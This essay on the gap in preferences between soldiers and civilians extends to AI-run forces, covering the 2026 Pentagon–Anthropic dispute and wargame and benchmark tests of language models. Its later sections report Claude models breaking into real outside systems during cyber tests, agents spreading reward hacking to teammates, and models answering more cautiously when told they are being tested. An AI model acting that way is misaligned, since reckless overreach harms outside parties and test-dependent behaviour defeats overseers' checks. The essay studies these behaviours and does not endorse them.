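The best evidence that training changes opinions concerns the protection of civilians in war. Ratner's *How to Train Your Dragoon* describes how the political scientist Andrew Bell asked cadets to choose among three goals that are hard to achieve together: accomplishing the mission, protecting one's own troops, and sparing civilians. Suppose an enemy outpost is beside a family's house. An airstrike would destroy the outpost at no risk to the soldiers but might kill the family. An attack on foot would spare the family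 but endanger the soldiers. Leaving the outpost alone would avoid both risks but allow the enemy to launch more attacks from it.

First-year cadets at West Point and in ROTC gave similar answers. They tended to accept killing a civilian to save a soldier but not to accomplish a mission. Seniors in both programs were less willing than first-years to kill civilians for the sake of a mission. West Point seniors also broadly opposed killing a civilian to save a soldier and were more willing to put their unit at risk. ROTC seniors answered both of those questions much as first-years did.

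Bell also surveyed students at civilian colleges, whose preferences stayed stable, so growing four years older does not explain the change. Bell compared different classes instead of following the same cadets, so the change could also come from cadets who cared less about civilians dropping out before their senior year. But turning majority support into majority opposition would have required many dropouts with very different opinions. The change was larger at West Point than in ROTC, which also fits an effect of training, because only West Point cadets live in a military environment full time.

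Bell, Gift and Monten (2022), in *The moral foundations of restraint*, asked whether such training removes differences between the parties. They surveyed cadets in 12 Army ROTC battalions and found that those who leaned Democratic generally gave more weight to protecting civilians than those who leaned Republican. This difference partly survived training in combat ethics and the law of war. They attribute the difference to moral values that cadets bring with them, which would make it a result of selection. In Bell's own study, ROTC changed cadets less than West Point did, so the difference might have narrowed further at West Point.

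Training is more likely to change opinions on subjects that the military deliberately teaches, such as when to call in an airstrike, than on subjects it doesn't, such as which party to join. An officer's party affiliation may therefore reflect selection, while his view of when to use airstrikes may come partly from his instructors.

### Evidence from other countries

If armed forces by themselves produced a gap, it should look similar in every country that has an army. Garnett and colleagues compared graduates of Canada's military colleges with civilians who had also gone on to higher education. Of 1,050 completed questionnaires, 809 were usable. The table gives average scores on scales from 0 to 10. Higher scores mean more interest in politics or a position further to the right.

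| | Graduates | Civilians | Difference | Difference after controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in politics | 7.36 | 6.80 | +0.56 | −0.21 |
| Left–right position | 5.44 | 4.90 | +0.54 | +0.31 |

The controls, which include age, sex, province and birthplace, reverse the difference in political interest, mainly because women made up 9 percent of the graduates and 55 percent of the civilians, and Canadian women reported less interest than men. The graduates were therefore more interested in politics because the colleges had admitted mostly men. The controls also remove about two-fifths of the ideological difference. The remaining 0.31 points could come from selection on other traits or from service, and Garnett and colleagues say they can't distinguish these with their survey. They cite an earlier study in which Canadian officer cadets moved to the right during their education, but its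 researchers could not determine whether military training or academic study was responsible.

Garnett and colleagues judge a gap of 0.31 on an 11-point scale too small to affect civil–military relations in Canada. They also cite research by Steinbrecher and Biehl, who found that soldiers in Germany believed the gap there was far greater than it was. That belief could do harm even where opinions barely differ, because a soldier who wrongly assumes that most civilians look down on the army has a reason to distrust them. Better information might help more than a change in recruitment.

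Haltiner and Weibull surveyed cadets and civilian students in 11 European countries, Turkey and South Africa. Garnett and colleagues report that differences in values depended more on each country's culture than on its military institutions. Another survey of European cadets found that most leaned right, though to varying degrees and with exceptions such as Poland. Armed forces in many countries seem to attract people from the right, but military life does not produce a gap of the same size everywhere.

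Conscription lotteries in Argentina and Denmark provide a stricter test of whether service changes attitudes. *The Long-Term Effect of Military Conscription on Personality and Beliefs* (Ertola Navajas, López Villalba and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 1,133 Argentine men born between 1958 and 1976, for whom a lottery based on identity numbers had decided who served. Conscripts were more conservative, more authoritarian and more likely to justify coups against elected governments than men the lottery had not selected. *Does universal conscription impose a civic penalty?* (Jakobsen and Serritzlew, 2026) reports a survey of Danish men 15 years after their time as conscripts and finds no effect on trust or national attachment. Danish conscription slightly reduced one measure of authoritarian attitudes, increased interest in politics and changed party support only slightly.

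Only 6 percent of the Argentine men replied to the survey invitation. This would bias the comparison only if conscripts with certain views were more or less willing to reply than other men with the same views. Conscripts were at least not over-represented, since 48.7 percent of respondents had numbers that made them liable to serve, close to the 47.7 percent in the population. The contrast with Denmark more likely comes from the difference between the two armies. Argentina was under military rule from 1976 to 1983, so many of the conscripts served in an army that had overthrown an elected government. If this explains the contrast, then what soldiers learn about civilian authority depends on how their own army treats it.

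Peacetime service may still reduce trust in democratic institutions in some places. *Military Culture and Institutional Trust* (Bove, Di Leo and Giani, 2022) compared the last men drafted in 15 European countries with the first men exempted when conscription ended. The exempted men trusted institutions more (by about 5 percent, according to The Loop's *Military conscription is no antidote to the political apathy of new generations*), while women of the same ages showed no change. Bove and his colleagues think the difference arises because conscripts form a close community with uniform values. The effect is small, and the Danish study didn't find it.

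### Promotion and dismissal

Promotion boards also decide which officers rise, and small preferences add up over a career. Suppose a group of young officers is half Republican and half Democratic, and at each of four promotions 55 percent of the Republicans and 50 percent of the Democrats advance. After the fourth, Republicans outnumber Democrats by 1.1⁴, or about 1.46, to 1 and make up 59 percent of those who remain, up from 50. The five-point advantage at each promotion would be hard to notice on a single board. Officers who resign because they feel out of place have the same effect.

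Civilian leaders can also directly change who holds the top ranks. Urben reports that President Trump fired fifteen senior generals and admirals in the first eight months of his second term, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the chief of naval operations. Trump had promised to remove "woke" generals. Urben accepts that a president may choose senior officers who will carry out his policies, but considers it unprecedented to purge officers for no apparent reason other than carrying out a predecessor's lawful orders. She argues that the firings create de facto loyalty tests for those still serving.

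The fifteen officers dismissed are a small share of the roughly 800 generals and admirals on active duty. Even if all fifteen had held one opinion and all their replacements held the opposite one, the share of generals and admirals with that opinion would have changed by less than two percentage points. The change could be much larger among the few who advise the president in person. The dismissals may also affect ambitious colonels who conclude that certain opinions are dangerous. In Feaver's terms, a higher expected penalty makes them more likely to obey without changing what they want. They may also hide their opinions from pollsters, in which case a survey would show the gap closing even though their opinions hadn't changed.

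Choosing officers who agree with one president can widen the gap with the next. In the earlier example, officers averaged 60 on willingness to use force, the president scored 65 and his successor scored 30. If the first president promoted officers until their average was also 65, he would close the 5-point gap during his own term, but his successor would face a gap of 35 points instead of 30.

Congress can disrupt promotions as well. Senator Tommy Tuberville blocked all promotions of generals and admirals for eleven months because he opposed a policy of reimbursing service members who traveled for abortions. A hold on everyone favors officers with particular opinions only if those who refuse to wait differ from those who stay. But officers learn from it that their careers can depend on a partisan dispute they had no part in.

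### How much each source explains

How much of the gap comes from selection and how much from service depends on the subject. For the party and ideology of American veterans, selection can account for the whole gap and perhaps more, because the best studies find that service either moved people slightly to the left or had no lasting effect. These studies mostly cover people who served for a few years, and they don't explain why the Republican share doubled among Holsti's officers. That probably happened because officers changed party mid-career or because Republicans stayed and advanced at higher rates.

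Training can be credited with the larger share of the gap in professional norms. In Bell's study, first-year cadets held similar views on harming civilians, and differences between West Point and ROTC cadets appeared only among seniors. The share due to promotion and dismissal can't yet be estimated, because the available surveys do not follow officers through the boards that select them.

The split between selection and service is least certain for views on the use of force, where disagreement bears most directly on civilian control. Bachman's recruits were only slightly more hawkish than their civilian peers, while the Triangle officers were markedly more reluctant than the civilian elite to intervene for humanitarian reasons. This suggests that much of the officers' reluctance developed after they joined, but the comparison is between young enlisted men and senior officers, who were asked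 different questions. To separate the two effects properly, researchers would have to ask new lieutenants how many deaths they would accept for each mission, then ask the same people again fifteen years later, including those who had left.

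## The 2026 dispute over Claude: where a gap in AI-run forces could come from

No military has handed most of its operational decisions to AI, so there is no AI-run force to survey. Armed forces do use AI to support human decisions, and in 2026 the U.S. Defense Department had a dispute with one of its suppliers, Anthropic, over how it could use Claude, the company's large language model, which is trained on text to answer questions and carry out tasks. A senior official complained that Anthropic had built a policy preference into Claude. If he was right, a preference gap can come from the company that builds an AI system, as well as from how a force enlists, trains and promotes its soldiers.

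### Two limits and a deadline

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Defense Department began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the department were looser than those for ordinary customers, and permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human involvement.

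In fall 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might do, and that existing law did not anticipate how much surveillance AI makes possible.

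The dispute grew more urgent after the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic asked Palantir, a contractor, whether the operation had used Claude. Anthropic called the question routine, but Michael took it as a warning. He wondered what would happen if "some refusal happened for the next fight like this one" (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*). Claude was then the only model the department had cleared for classified work.

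On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. Otherwise, Hegseth said, he would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Amodei refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for the department to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The designation became formal on March 3, but the next day Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close".

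### Contract terms and dispositions

Michael made his complaint on television in March. Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic’s ‘Soul’ Creates a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that he objected to "a different policy preference that is baked into the model through its constitution". Claude's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Michael said such preferences could leave troops with ineffective weapons and body armor.

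His complaint combines a contract term, which restricts what the customer may do, with a disposition, which is a tendency of the model itself, such as refusing certain requests. A company that openly declines to sell a service on the buyer's terms is not shirking in Feaver's sense, because civilians know its position and can hire someone else. A model that stopped working halfway through a raid would be much closer to an officer who drags his feet, since civilians might learn of the disagreement only when they needed the model most.

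The two limits were contract terms. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic had no technical way to enforce it and could not see what the department did with Claude. Claude Gov includes a monitor that assigns risk scores to requests, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. An officer who used Claude Gov to run an autonomous weapon would have broken the contract without Anthropic knowing. The contract did not determine whether the model would have refused.

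Claude does have dispositions, and they have caused trouble for a government customer. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to resolve the problem. The company's legal complaint, quoted in Nossel's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality*, describes the version for the military as "less prone to refuse requests that would be prohibited in the civilian context". That description weakens Michael's claim about the version his department was using, but it supports his broader premise that the supplier has a large say in what a model will and won't do.

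Anthropic answered that the military makes military decisions, that the company had never objected to a particular operation, and that it could not interfere with one. A deployed Claude model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. To change Claude's behavior, the company has to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before use. The government eventually dropped its argument that Anthropic might interfere during an operation and argued instead that it might "poison" a future version.

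### Critics of both sides

Gizmodo argued that a military that truly feared Claude would have removed it at once, but the military was still using Claude in the war with Iran. Michael replied that nobody can remove a deeply embedded system overnight. That is a fair practical point, but it doesn't explain why he was still trying to close a deal after the designation.

Nossel called the government's approach rash and punitive but also criticized Anthropic. She found it unclear whether the company considers autonomous killing and mass surveillance intolerable or merely thinks Claude isn't ready for them. Amodei's statements support both readings. The difference affects the size of the gap, because an objection based on reliability should disappear as the models improve, while an objection of principle would remain.

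The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* makes the best case for the government. It argues that a supplier that can withhold, alter or set conditions on a vital technology creates a risk for the military even if it doesn't intend sabotage. This argument doesn't depend on Anthropic having bad motives, which the government had trouble showing. But it applies to every AI company, and the department conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government said Anthropic was different because the department no longer trusted it.

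### The position in December 2026

Two courts have ruled in opposite ways under different laws. On August 27 Judge Lin ruled that Hegseth had misused a statute about sabotage by adversaries and that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist a week later. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld, 2–1, a parallel designation made under a broader 2018 law. The August ruling remained in effect, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

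The appeals court's reasoning bears more directly on AI-run forces. In May, the judges in the majority had already suggested that AI's unpredictability and distrust of the vendor might be reason enough for the label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes their opinion, which accepts that Anthropic shapes Claude with "noble intentions" but holds that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." They were not persuaded by the argument that deployed models do not change, because the department will need new versions and Anthropic shapes each one through training. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, saying she thought the law covered deception and subversion, not a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions.

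On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant a rehearing. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. The second designation therefore still stands. The department has meanwhile turned to other suppliers. In September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

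### The text and the developer

Changing suppliers settles the argument over contract terms, but the new models have dispositions too. A language model first learns by predicting the next words in a vast collection of text, and it can absorb opinions that nobody chose to give it. Judge Lin listed among the undisputed facts that models can reflect "skewed or mistaken judgments embedded in their training data". If historians wrote ten pages about every crisis that led to war and one page about every crisis that did not, a model that learned from their books might overestimate the danger of war and recommend striking first. The court's finding establishes only that such skews can occur. Measuring their direction in military decisions requires testing the models.

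Developers then put the model through post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant with set habits and priorities. This stage uses written principles such as Claude's constitution. In Nextgov's *The Pentagon's 'woke AI' problem*, the political scientist Valerie Wirtschafter describes tests that suggest how much a developer can change. She gave several leading models two political quizzes, with more than 80 questions in total, several times each. Claude Sonnet 4 answered readily, often at length, while its successor, Sonnet 4.5, regularly declined to take a position. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, shifted its answers toward Musk's politics, and Musk had publicly pushed through a "fix" after disliking one of its replies.

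Wirtschafter concluded that the government had removed one of the more politically neutral models by blacklisting Claude. Her evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that Sonnet 4.5 was unusually reluctant to state a political view. A model that declines a quiz question may still favor one side when it summarizes intelligence or ranks targets, just as an officer who won't name a party may still have one. Wirtschafter acknowledges that quizzes miss this kind of bias and that small changes in wording can alter a model's answers. Party was also a poor guide to officers' views on the use of force, so a politically neutral model could still differ sharply from a president about a particular war.

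Civilians may also not know what a developer has done in post-training. In the California case, the government said it was concerned about undisclosed guardrails in Anthropic's products, according to Lawfare. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would secretly sabotage Claude, but she accepted that many defense technology vendors could add unwanted functions to an update undetected if they wanted to. A gap created this way could escape the monitoring that Feaver's model depends on.

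### Training that rewards finishing the task

Michael was afraid that a model would stop when the military needed it to continue. The clearest incidents of 2026 involved the opposite problem. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

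Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) judged this behavior misaligned, meaning that it was not what the developer intended. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Anthropic trained the models and has an interest in the result, though calling their behavior misaligned and reckless does not flatter the company.

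Developers commonly train models to carry out long tasks by rewarding success. If a model is rewarded for breaking into a target but not for pausing to check whether it is real, the model may learn to keep going. The incidents fit this explanation but don't prove it, because the testers' false assurance that everything was simulated also encouraged the models to continue.

In a military version of the problem, a president orders an AI-run force to disable an enemy's air defenses without striking anything across a border. The force finds a radar station just over the line, treats the evidence of its location as doubtful, and destroys it. The force has worked hard at its mission, but Feaver would still call this shirking, because the president cared more about respecting the border than destroying the radar. An "all lawful uses" clause would not prevent this. Changing suppliers would not prevent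 it either, judging by CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

### The buyer's tuning and instructions

The military can also change a model after buying it, either by fine-tuning it (training it further on the military's own examples) or by giving it standing instructions that apply to every request. Nossel quotes a passage from Claude's constitution saying that operators, the organizations that deploy Claude, may want to alter its default behavior and that Claude should generally go along. Vincent reported in September that the department had begun deploying "military-tuned" versions of leading models.

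Tuning could close or open a gap, depending on whose examples the department uses. Suppose the department tunes a model on the recommendations of senior officers who share the Triangle officers' reluctance about peacekeeping. The model would learn that reluctance and carry it into its advice to a president who favors peacekeeping. The developer would have contributed nothing to this gap. If the department used the president's own past decisions instead, the gap would close until the next president took office.

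Instructions are easier to change than training, because a new administration could rewrite them in a day, but they are also less certain to work. In the cybersecurity incidents, the models' instructions mistakenly described a simulation, and the models gave that description more weight than the evidence against it. A commander whose instructions contained a similar mistake could not count on the model to notice it.

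### Agents that copy one another

An AI-run force would consist of many agents working together, and agents can pick up behavior from their teammates. Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting credit for a task by cheating. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the agents kept cheating on new tasks.

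Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256. Of those with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Suppose 100 agents in such a network have a cheating neighbor and 156 do not. At those rates, about 47 agents would cheat, or 18 percent of the network. An inspector who had tested only agents without cheating neighbors would have expected about 5, or 2 percent.

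These experiments show that testing agents separately can badly underestimate how much they will misbehave as a group. They involved cheating on tasks, though, so they do not show that views on the use of force would spread in the same way. Soldiers also influence one another, as when a few open refusals gave others the courage to disobey. The finding that rejection gave little protection is worrying for anyone hoping to enforce rules by example, as armies do when they court-martial a looter to deter others.

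### How far the human comparison holds

Selection and socialization explain most of the known gap between soldiers and civilians, and each possible source of an AI gap has a rough human counterpart.

| Source of a gap in an AI-run force | Nearest human counterpart | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Text the model learns from | Upbringing before enlistment | The developer |
| Post-training and written principles | Military academy | The developer |
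| Rewards for finishing tasks | Promotion for getting results | The developer |
| Fine-tuning and instructions | Training and orders in the unit | The military |
| Other agents | Comrades | Whoever designs and supervises the group |

Selection happens when the military chooses its models. Michael said he wanted several suppliers on the same terms, and the department brought in OpenAI and xAI after the break with Anthropic. But it was selecting companies by their willingness to sign a contract. A developer that accepts every lawful use may still have trained a model that refuses some of them, or one that pursues its tasks recklessly. This is like promoting every officer who signs a pledge of obedience without checking how they behaved in command.

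The comparison fails most obviously because thousands of AI agents may be copies of one model, whereas officers differ from one another even when they attended the same academy. Suppose an army has 100 human commanders, each with a 10 percent chance of refusing a certain order, and they decide independently. About ten will refuse, and the president can work around them. If 100 copies of one model take their place, and that model has a 10 percent chance of containing a disposition to refuse, the expected number of refusals is still ten. But most likely none of the copies will refuse, and there is a 10 percent chance that all of them will, in which case the army loses its whole command at once.

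Real copies would behave less uniformly, because their instructions and circumstances would differ and their output is partly random. Still, asking 1,000 copies the same question is closer to interviewing one officer 1,000 times than to surveying 1,000 officers. Michael's wish for redundancy therefore makes sense, and it resembles Wood's case for competition among the services. Using several models would offer less protection if their developers had trained them on much the same text with much the same rewards.

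A second difference is that the developer acts as another principal. Wood pointed out that American officers already answer to both the president and Congress, but voters elect both of those, and they don't elect Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI. When a developer's principles conflict with a lawful order, a model that follows the principles is working for the company and shirking toward the president. The military can rewrite the curriculum at its own academies, but it controls a model's post-training only if it trains the model itself or makes control a condition of purchase.

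Punishment also works differently for AI models. In Feaver's account, officers obey partly because they fear dismissal, but a deployed model that does not change cannot learn from a later penalty. Civilians can replace the model, have the developer train a successor, or put pressure on the developer. Anthropic told the appeals court that the designation might cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in canceled contracts. Henderson warned that any replacement would also have to choose between accepting the secretary's demands and risking the same designation. This pressure gives developers a strong reason to drop restrictions from their contracts, but it does not change what their models learned in training.

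## Testing language models on decisions about war

A developer can accept every contract term the military asks for without knowing what its model would do in a crisis. To find out, researchers have tested models with methods used to study people, mainly wargames and survey experiments. A preference gap would appear as a difference between a model's answers and those of the civilians who give the orders. So far the tests have mostly left out those civilians, and the models' answers have depended heavily on how researchers asked the questions.

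### One wargame for experts and models

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same wargame to 214 national security experts and to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, three OpenAI models that are now well out of date. The experts came from the military, intelligence, government and universities, and played in 48 teams. In the game, an American carrier group faces many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The players advise a president who has ranked three priorities: protecting American service members, limiting damage to the ships, and avoiding escalation. They first recommend when to fire and how to use a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon then misfires, causing casualties among the Chinese militia, and the players plan a response to China's reaction.

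Players could choose among 21 actions over the two moves. GPT-3.5 matched the human teams on 16 of them, meaning it chose each about as often as they did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. These counts probably overstate the agreement, because an action counted as a match whenever the researchers could not detect a difference. With 48 human teams and 80 simulated games, if half the human teams chose an action, the model's rate would have to differ from theirs by about 18 percentage points to be statistically significant.

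The counts also give every action equal weight. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon select targets. GPT-3.5 fired at the Chinese vessels more often when the researchers told it the president's priorities than when they didn't. Those priorities included avoiding escalation, but protecting American lives ranked higher, so the model may have been following the ranking rather than disobeying.

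Among teams of human experts that chose de-escalatory actions in the first move, 65 percent chose aggressive ones in the second, compared with 73 percent for GPT-4 and about 85 percent for the other two models. The human figure has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the experts may not have been more likely than GPT-4 to stay restrained.

A more basic problem with using the study to test preferences is that the researchers told each model to simulate a team of human players and report what that team would do. This measures how well a model imitates experts, not what it would choose itself. The imitation was also shallow, since simulated players rarely disagreed, and describing all of them as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to their decisions. Longer simulated discussions, however, led to more aggressive choices.

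### Twenty models and one added sentence

In *The Prompt War* (2025), Maxim Chupilkin, a political scientist at Oxford, asked models for their own decisions in a conjoint experiment that varied seven features of a possible invasion. GPT-4o-mini rated its willingness to order an invasion from 0 to 100 in 640 invented situations, 100 times each. Strong domestic support raised the score by about 26 points and a high chance of victory by about 23. Harms such as military and civilian deaths lowered it by 10 points or less. Average scores for other models ranged from 2.1 for GPT-4o to 39.1 for Claude Sonnet 3.5, so a military's choice of supplier could matter a great deal.

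A second experiment tested whether such answers change when a model is told it is being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, used 20 recent models from 13 developers, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The prompt cast each model as the leader of a country deciding whether to start a full-scale war to force another government to change its policy. It then gave five forecasts, each either low or high: the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Every model rated each of the 32 resulting scenarios ten times. Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start of the prompt, for a total of 12,800 judgments.

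The added sentence reduced average willingness to start a war from 20.7 to 7.3, a drop of 13.4 points with a margin of error of about 3. Scores fell for all 20 models. The smallest drop was 5.4 points, for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score fell from 26.8 to 0.1, which means it refused war in almost every scenario.

The sentence also changed which forecasts mattered most. Every combination was tested equally often, so a forecast's effect is the average score in the 16 scenarios where it is high minus the average in the 16 where it is low. But the sentence narrowed the range of scores, which would shrink every effect even if the forecasts' relative importance stayed the same. Chupilkin therefore measured the effects in standard deviations, which adjusts for how spread out each model's scores were.

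| Forecast raised from low to high | Direction | Size of effect without the sentence | Size of effect with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | More willing | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Civilian victims | Less willing | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Domestic support | More willing | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Military victims | Less willing | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Economic cost | Less willing | 0.29 | 0.08 |

Without the sentence, success was the most important factor for 17 models and civilian victims for three. With it, civilian victims came first for 12 models and success for eight. This shift happened mainly because the models gave less weight to success. The weight they gave to civilian victims rose only slightly, within the margin of error. They also gave less weight to military victims and economic cost, so the sentence did not make them more sensitive to the harms of war in general.

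The experiment cannot show that the models behaved well because they were being tested. The sentence mentioned a test but also named the standard, "human values", which a model could have treated as an instruction about how to decide. An officer might also answer differently after hearing that a questionnaire measured respect for the laws of war. Chupilkin acknowledges that his design cannot separate the effects of "tested", "alignment" and "human values". A third version with the sentence "You are tested for strategic skill" would help separate them. If it also lowered scores, the mention of a test would probably be the cause, but if it raised them, the models would be adjusting to whatever quality the test was said to measure.

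The added sentence could reverse the direction of a measured preference gap. Suppose, hypothetically, that Chupilkin had put the same 32 scenarios to civilian officials and their average was 15. Without the added sentence, the models would be 5.7 points more willing to start a war than the officials (20.7 − 15). With it, they would be 7.7 points less willing (7.3 − 15). Two researchers who tested the same models on the same wars would therefore give the president opposite warnings, one that the force was too eager to fight and the other that it was too reluctant.

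The version without the sentence may not show the models' true preferences, because a request to rate a full-scale war from 0 to 100, with no maps, intelligence or named countries, already looks like a test. If some models recognized it as one, both averages partly reflect a reaction to being tested.

### Five answers to the same question

Chupilkin's scenarios were deliberately bare. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used 151 more detailed scenarios written by two international relations experts. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed state must decide how far to escalate a crisis. The rest concern arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons, and stopping other states from acquiring them. The researchers, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, varied which country made the decision and sometimes added sentences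 that increased the pressure, such as a warning that the state's survival was at stake. Eight models answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Recommendations to use nuclear weapons made up less than 2 percent of every model's answers, and Claude never made one.

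The country mattered more than the added pressure. The models' average nuclear share was 31 percent when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States, while the sentences that added pressure raised it by at most 8 points. The difference between countries may be reasonable, because real states have different nuclear doctrines. In a small sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. A study of an American force should therefore use the American figure, not the average for all nine countries.

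The models often answered the same prompt differently. A model's five answers to an escalation prompt all agreed only 43 percent of the time, ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. For 24 percent of these prompts, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time, but the models showed only a slight preference for particular positions, so the shuffling probably explains little of the inconsistency.

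Even if a model gave its usual answer to every prompt 85 percent of the time, all five answers would agree on only 44 percent of prompts (0.85⁵), which is close to the actual figure. At least four of the five would agree on about 84 percent, but in the benchmark they did so on only 67 percent. The models must therefore have been fairly consistent on some crises and much less consistent on others.

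### When an answer is a preference

Suppose two models both choose a nuclear option 20 percent of the time. Model A chooses one in the same 20 of 100 scenarios every time, while Model B has a 20 percent chance of choosing one in any scenario. Model A has something like a preference, because civilians could learn which scenarios lead it to choose a nuclear option and avoid using it in those. For Model B, they could learn only the 20 percent rate. If Model B were asked about each scenario five times, all five answers would agree on whether to choose a nuclear option in only about 33 percent of scenarios (0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵).

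Real models fall between these extremes. If GLM had chosen nuclear options at random at its overall rate of 23 percent, it would have given both nuclear and non-nuclear answers on about 73 percent of prompts. It did so on 34 percent, so the details of a crisis clearly affected its choices. DeepSeek was less stable, with mixed answers on 42 percent of prompts, and those prompts produced 78 percent of its nuclear recommendations.

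Developers could make a model's answers more uniform by lowering its temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. But the answers would be no more meaningful if they still changed with details that should be irrelevant. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that the language of the question can be such a detail. In an invented board game, a model advised a country that could destroy a defenseless opponent with nuclear weapons. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of English games and 17 percent of Japanese ones.

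In another version of the test, the country was already winning and had no need to launch. Claude Sonnet launched in 40 percent of ordinary English games. The rate rose to 93 percent when Touchent told it to write all its reasoning in English, which it presumably would have done anyway. When the prompt was in English but told it to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37 percent. These figures are imprecise because each condition had only 30 games, but the gap between 93 percent and the other two rates is far too large to be due to chance. Five of the nine models were more consistent than Claude across languages, but they launched in most games in every language.

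These results also don't show how willing any model is to use nuclear weapons. Touchent chose the board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Launching a nuclear weapon in a game harms nobody, so a person who does it hasn't revealed a preference for nuclear war.

An answer is better evidence of a preference if it stays the same when the question is repeated, reworded or translated, or its options are reordered, but changes with facts that ought to matter, such as the number of civilians who would die. It is unknown whether officers would meet this standard, because surveys rarely ask an officer the same question twice, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' consistency. Some of the officers in the Triangle survey might have named a very different number of acceptable deaths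 a week later, though they might also have remembered their first answer and noticed the contradiction. The five runs of a model in the benchmark were independent, so no run could take account of the others.

### Evaluation reactivity and social desirability

Chupilkin calls the change he found "evaluation reactivity", meaning that a model's answers depend on whether it is told what the test is for. The closest human counterpart is social desirability bias. An officer who privately thinks civilians should stay out of military decisions may still endorse civilian control on a questionnaire because officers are expected to.

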